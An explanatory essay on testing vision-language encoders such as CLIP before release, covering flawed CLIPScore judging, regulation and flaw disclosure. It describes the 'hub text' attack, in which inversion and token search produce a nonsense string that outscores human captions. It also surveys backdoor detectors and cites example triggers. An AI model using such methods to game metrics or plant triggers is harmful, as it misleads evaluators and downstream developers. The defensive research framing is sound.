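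Each interface is worth testing separately, even without an attacker. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, linear probes on the text embeddings matched attributes to objects with over 80% accuracy, regardless of how many objects the scene contained. On the image embeddings, accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes. A good result for one encoder is therefore weak evidence about the other. Xiang and colleagues found the same with backdoors, which could be almost fully effective through one interface and absent from another.

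#### Separating inherited from common failures

The unrelated encoder is the most important addition, because some prompts are hard for any generator. Call the new encoder N and the unrelated one U. Before generating any pictures, the laboratory collects one set of prompts whose embeddings nearly collide in N but not in U, and another set where the reverse is true. It then gives both sets to both generators. If $f_{e,p}$ is the failure rate with encoder $e$ on the prompts chosen for encoder $p$, an estimate of the inherited failures is

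$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(f_{N,N} - f_{U,N}) + (f_{U,U} - f_{N,U})\right].$$

Suppose the generator with N fails on 70% of the prompts chosen for N and 35% of those chosen for U, while the generator with U fails on 40% and 60%. The generator with N fails 30 percentage points more often than the other on N's prompts, and the generator with U fails 25 points more often on U's prompts. $\Delta$ is the average of these differences, 27.5 points. A difference in difficulty between the prompt sets that affects both generators equally cancels out, as does a general difference in quality between the generators. With 200 prompts in each set, the margin of error is about 7 points.

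That margin does not account for random variation between training runs. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, unsafe output varied by almost 9 points between random seeds with the same data and encoder, so the laboratory should train each generator several times. Prompts whose embeddings collide in both encoders need separate treatment, because a failure on one of them may come from either encoder even though both generators make the same mistake.

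This step takes a lot of compute. If each run used as much as those in Wang and colleagues' encoder comparison, three training runs for each of two encoders would take about 1,340 processor-days. That is more than 40% of what OpenAI needed to train CLIP ViT-L/14, though on different chips. Replacing the encoder in a finished generator and training the generator further, the method used for Wan 2.1, would probably take less compute. It might also work for an open 3D system such as TRELLIS. However, a generator that began with another encoder may keep some of the behavior it learned with that encoder.

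#### Testing each new version

A new version can correct one error and introduce others. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) examined corrections meant to bring CLIP's image and text embeddings closer. In the worst setting of one correction, 33,804 answers changed from right to wrong. On average, 67.2% of these wrong answers fell into five categories. A laboratory that compares only average accuracy could miss large losses in a few categories, so it should list every answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It should also run the new version in existing generators, because the embeddings can become useless to those generators even when CLIP scores stay exactly the same.

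### Why CLIP cannot mark its own work

Someone has to judge all these pictures, and human raters are slow. Many researchers use CLIPScore, an automatic measure that Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2021 for image captions. For a text embedding $t$ and an image embedding $v$, it is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(t,v) = 2.5 \times \max\left(\cos(t,v),\, 0\right).$$

When two prompts share an embedding, CLIPScore gives a picture the same score for either prompt, so a developer who relies on it may choose the worse generator. Suppose that "a few cups" and "many cups" share an embedding, and that pictures of many cups score 0.80 and pictures of a few cups score 0.76. A generator that always draws many cups gets one prompt wrong but averages 0.80, while a generator that draws both correctly averages 0.78.

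Two recent papers describe other weaknesses that the measure inherits from CLIP. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) points out that CLIP represents an image with one vector, which limits what the score can show about a particular region, and suggests that CLIP's training lets a dominant attribute suppress others. According to *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the scores fall in too narrow a range to reflect partial mismatches in long descriptions.

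In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) showed how far the score can depart from meaning. They looked for one text that would score highly with almost any picture. The best possible embedding for this is the average of all the image embeddings after each is rescaled to length one. That is easy to calculate, but finding words that produce it is hard. They trained a language model to turn embeddings back into text, then improved its best attempt by replacing one token at a time. For a small version of CLIP, the search took about three and a half hours on eight processors.

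The result is a nonsense string beginning "today color photo". Deguchi and colleagues compared it with each picture's human-written captions and repeated the search with other CLIP-type models. The table gives four of the ten.

| Model | Human captions, COCO | Nonsense text, COCO | Nonsense wins, COCO | Nonsense wins, nocaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 78.6% | 71.1% |
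| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 54.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 65.9% | 35.4% |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 | 0.837 | 1.023 | 90.0% | 41.1% |

The researchers tuned each text on COCO pictures, so the results on nocaps, a collection with many other kinds of object, better indicate how the texts perform on unfamiliar pictures. The effect on nocaps is smaller but still large. Apple's model is the most easily fooled on COCO, even though its scores usually agree well with human judgements.

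Part of the explanation is that CLIP places images and texts in largely separate regions, as earlier work cited by Tran and Rossetto found. Even a good caption therefore has a fairly low cosine similarity with its picture. For the smallest model, the human captions average 0.30 and the nonsense text averages 0.34. During the search, the nonsense text moved away from the other texts and towards the middle of the images.

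The same flaw affects search. When Deguchi and colleagues added the nonsense text for Apple's model to a collection of captions, the share of searches with a correct top result fell from 70.4% to 41.1%. They also tested an ordinary caption with CLIP ViT-B/32, and it did no harm.

They did not test generators, and a nonsense string is different from an erroneous agreement between two sensible prompts. But they cite earlier work in which researchers made images that matched unrelated texts. A developer who trains a generator to raise its CLIP score might therefore get pictures that score well but look wrong to people.

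### Judges with other components

Deguchi and colleagues suggest that other encoders or language models could detect the nonsense text. Detecting errors in pictures also needs a judge that doesn't share the encoder's weakness, and several kinds are available.

Human raters are the most independent alternative to CLIPScore, though they disagree about vague prompts. Object detectors can check the number and position of objects, but they miss objects in crowded images. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so it has none of CLIP's problems with language, but it can only compare images with each other and cannot measure whether an image matches a prompt. Vision-language models can check images against nearly any prompt, which makes them the most common replacement for CLIPScore.

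A panel of several such models can look more independent than it is. *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026), a paper on building damage in satellite images, used four models to judge captions: two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL-8B and Ministral 3. None is a CLIP model, but two come from the same family. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to make GRAN-TED. If this panel judged pictures from a generator with the GRAN-TED encoder, Qwen3-VL-8B could misread a prompt in the same way as the generator and mark the wrong picture as correct. Vision-language models may also share an image encoder, as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo do.

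The laboratory can test its judges before relying on them. In this proposed test, which would require few resources, it would collect real photographs of, say, tables with few cups and tables with many, give each judge both captions, and exclude any judge that can't match the captions to the photographs.

### What backdoor detectors can establish

Backdoors need a different kind of test, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, the first method for examining an encoder directly for backdoors. It searches for the smallest patch that can be added to all pictures to make their embeddings nearly identical. This patch is much smaller for an encoder with a backdoor than for an ordinary one.

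In one example, different pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.22 in a clean encoder and 0.24 in an altered one, so the two encoders looked alike. Adding the trigger to the pictures raised the similarity to 0.29 in the clean encoder and 0.99 in the altered one.

Feng and colleagues also showed why testing a finished product is not enough. They trained three classifiers on one altered encoder and ran two standard detectors on each. Both detectors flagged only the classifier whose training data included the attacker's target. A developer could therefore get a clean result for a product and wrongly conclude that its encoder is safe. Conversely, no test of the encoders would find the backdoors that *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) addresses, because the attacker plants them while adapting CLIP to a new task and leaves both encoders intact.

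DECREE works only on image encoders and detects only fixed triggers that affect every kind of picture. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that there are still few defences for image encoders and that most need the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads an encoder doesn't have. Text encoders, which matter most for generators, are harder to examine because a trigger can be any character, word or phrase. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares detectors on attacks whose triggers include an invisible character, the words "beautiful cat" and the sentence "I like this photo."

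*TokenScanner* (2026) tests LoRAs, small add-ons that change a generator's behaviour, by measuring how strongly they respond to each token in the vocabulary, in both the generator and the text encoder. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger or generating pictures. A similar scan might work for a new version of an encoder if the developer has a trusted old version for comparison. CLIP's vocabulary is small enough to test every token, but there are about 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens. A scan of single tokens would find a two-word trigger only if one of the words caused an unusual response by itself.

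Other detectors examine prompts while a system is running. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed that a trigger tends to make the attention maps of all the words in a prompt look alike. The better of their two methods had an average F1 score of 88.9% on two attacks, a measure that reflects both missed triggers and false alarms. If the tests for each attack used equal numbers of ordinary and triggered prompts, the results imply that the method wrongly flagged about 3% of ordinary prompts for one attack and 23% for the other. If one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, nearly all the alarms would be false. The method also requires the complete generator, and it can't find a backdoor until somebody types the trigger.

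The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies that began in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main approaches. Looking for unusual statistics in a model's weights is fast and works best on small models when clean examples are available, but is much less effective on large ones. Very simple statistics may not work at all. In one TrojAI round from 2022, using the average size of the weights to detect trojans was no better than guessing, according to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024). Searching for the trigger itself, as DECREE does, takes more computation but was arguably the most successful approach.

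Reese and colleagues conclude that the range of possible text inputs makes traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, which recent generators use as encoders. Methods for one kind of model often failed on another, so a method that works on image classifiers may not work on text encoders. Even after removing a known backdoor, a defender cannot be certain that the model is clean.

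A detector can thus provide good evidence that an encoder contains a particular kind of backdoor. If the detector finds nothing, the encoder probably has no backdoor of the kinds the detector was tested on, but this doesn't show that the encoder is safe. A positive result does not prove sabotage, because TrojAI found that models often develop "natural" trojans from accidental patterns in their training data, such as cows that nearly always stand on grass. None of these methods is designed to find ordinary errors, such as an encoder confusing "few" with "many".

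### Who has to test or disclose

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that, as a rough criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

CLIP ViT-L/14, whose text encoder the first Stable Diffusion uses, does not meet either part of this criterion. OpenAI trained it on 256 V100 processors for 12 days, and even at that chip's peak speed of $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, the total is

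$$256 \times 12 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{22}.$$

That is a third of the threshold, and CLIP produces vectors, not text or pictures. The criterion is only indicative, because the Act defines these models by how general they are and how many tasks they can perform. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties are unlikely to apply to an encoder of this size, although it could be argued that CLIP fits the Act's definition.

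Encoders based on language models, by contrast, can exceed the threshold. Qwen3 generates text, and its developers report training it on 36 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, training the 8-billion-parameter version took about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, 17 times the threshold. The Act normally requires the developer of such a model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. But it exempts models with a free and open-source licence from this duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of exempt models must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy.

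Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, to agree in writing with the suppliers of its components on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. It exempts suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. OpenAI released CLIP under such a licence, so the exemption should cover it. The requirement also does not apply to most image generators, because they are not high-risk systems. The Act's recitals encourage developers of open components to publish model cards and similar documentation, but do not require it.

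A company that sells access to a large image generator may have the legal duties of a general-purpose model developer. It would then have to describe the generator's limitations to its business customers, including limitations that come from the encoder. The law therefore puts more responsibility on this company than on the developer of an open encoder.

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary generative AI profile that lists "value chain and component integration" among twelve risks. The institute warns that organisations may use third-party data and models that they haven't properly vetted or can't trace, and advises reassessing a third-party model before using it for a purpose that the original tests did not cover. Reese and colleagues go somewhat further and recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test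 models before using them in critical systems. They also advise checking each model's origin and monitoring it once it is running. This advice is for organisations that use models, and it doesn't oblige the developer of a free encoder to do anything.

### Telling downstream developers about a flaw

If a laboratory finds an erroneous agreement and publishes the encoder anyway, it could still help developers by describing the flaw. They could then choose another encoder, add a second one, or rewrite the affected prompts. At present, someone who discovers a flaw after release has no reliable way to reach the developers who use the component.

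Deguchi and colleagues' paper on hub texts appeared at a conference whose ethics policy asks for evidence of coordinated disclosure when a paper reveals a new security weakness. Coordinated disclosure normally means warning the affected developers before publication. The researchers argue that the rule does not apply because hubs were already a well-known weakness of embeddings. That is reasonable, but the texts that exploit particular models were new, and a company that uses one of those models for search may never read the paper.

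*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by Shayne Longpre and others, recommends borrowing several practices from software security. Researchers would submit flaws in a standard format. Developers would run programmes to receive the reports and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared service would pass each report to other developers whose systems might have the same flaw. For encoders, this service matters most, because one report could concern hundreds of systems.

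A useful report about an encoder would include the exact version, the interface, and pairs of prompts that anyone can test. It should also record whether the error has appeared in finished generators or only in the embeddings. A service such as Hugging Face could then search for identical copies by their checksums. This would find many of the encoders bundled with generators, but it would miss quantized copies, whose files differ, and could not reach closed systems. This is also a proposal, and it would work best if generators listed their components in a machine-readable form.

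How quickly to publish a flaw depends on how much the report would help an attacker. If an encoder confuses "few" and "many", developers and users benefit from learning this early, and an attacker gains little from it. With a hub text or a backdoor trigger, an attacker could use the report before developers have made changes, so a short delay makes sense.

### The case against heavy testing before release

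A small team could not afford the full test plan, mainly because of the reference generators, and the developer of a free encoder earns nothing from the systems that use it. If the law required testing before release, universities and non-profit groups might stop publishing encoders, leaving everyone else to depend on a few large companies. Developers might also publish less information about their models to avoid responsibility for how others use them.

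An encoder's developer also cannot foresee all its uses. If Radford and colleagues had tested CLIP thoroughly in 2021, they would have had good reason to focus on the image features and the pooled embedding, which it was trained to produce. Stable Diffusion, released the following year, used the token embeddings instead.

Developers still have to test each finished system, because a generator with a good encoder can ignore large numbers, and someone can add a backdoor later even if the encoder is intact. Money spent on testing the encoder is partly wasted if those tests only confirm errors that tests of the finished systems would find anyway.

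These objections are strong against the reference generators but much weaker against the search for erroneous agreement. MultiMon can find suspicious pairs without pictures, and a text-only test can take minutes. One laboratory would need far less effort to find a flaw in an encoder than a hundred developers who each had to discover it separately.

Because the tests differ so much in cost, it makes sense to divide the work. The laboratory could run the cheap tests before release and publish the results, including the failures. The expensive comparison could wait until many systems use the encoder, when the companies that profit from it could share the cost. CLIP ViT-L/14 has long been used widely enough to justify that comparison.
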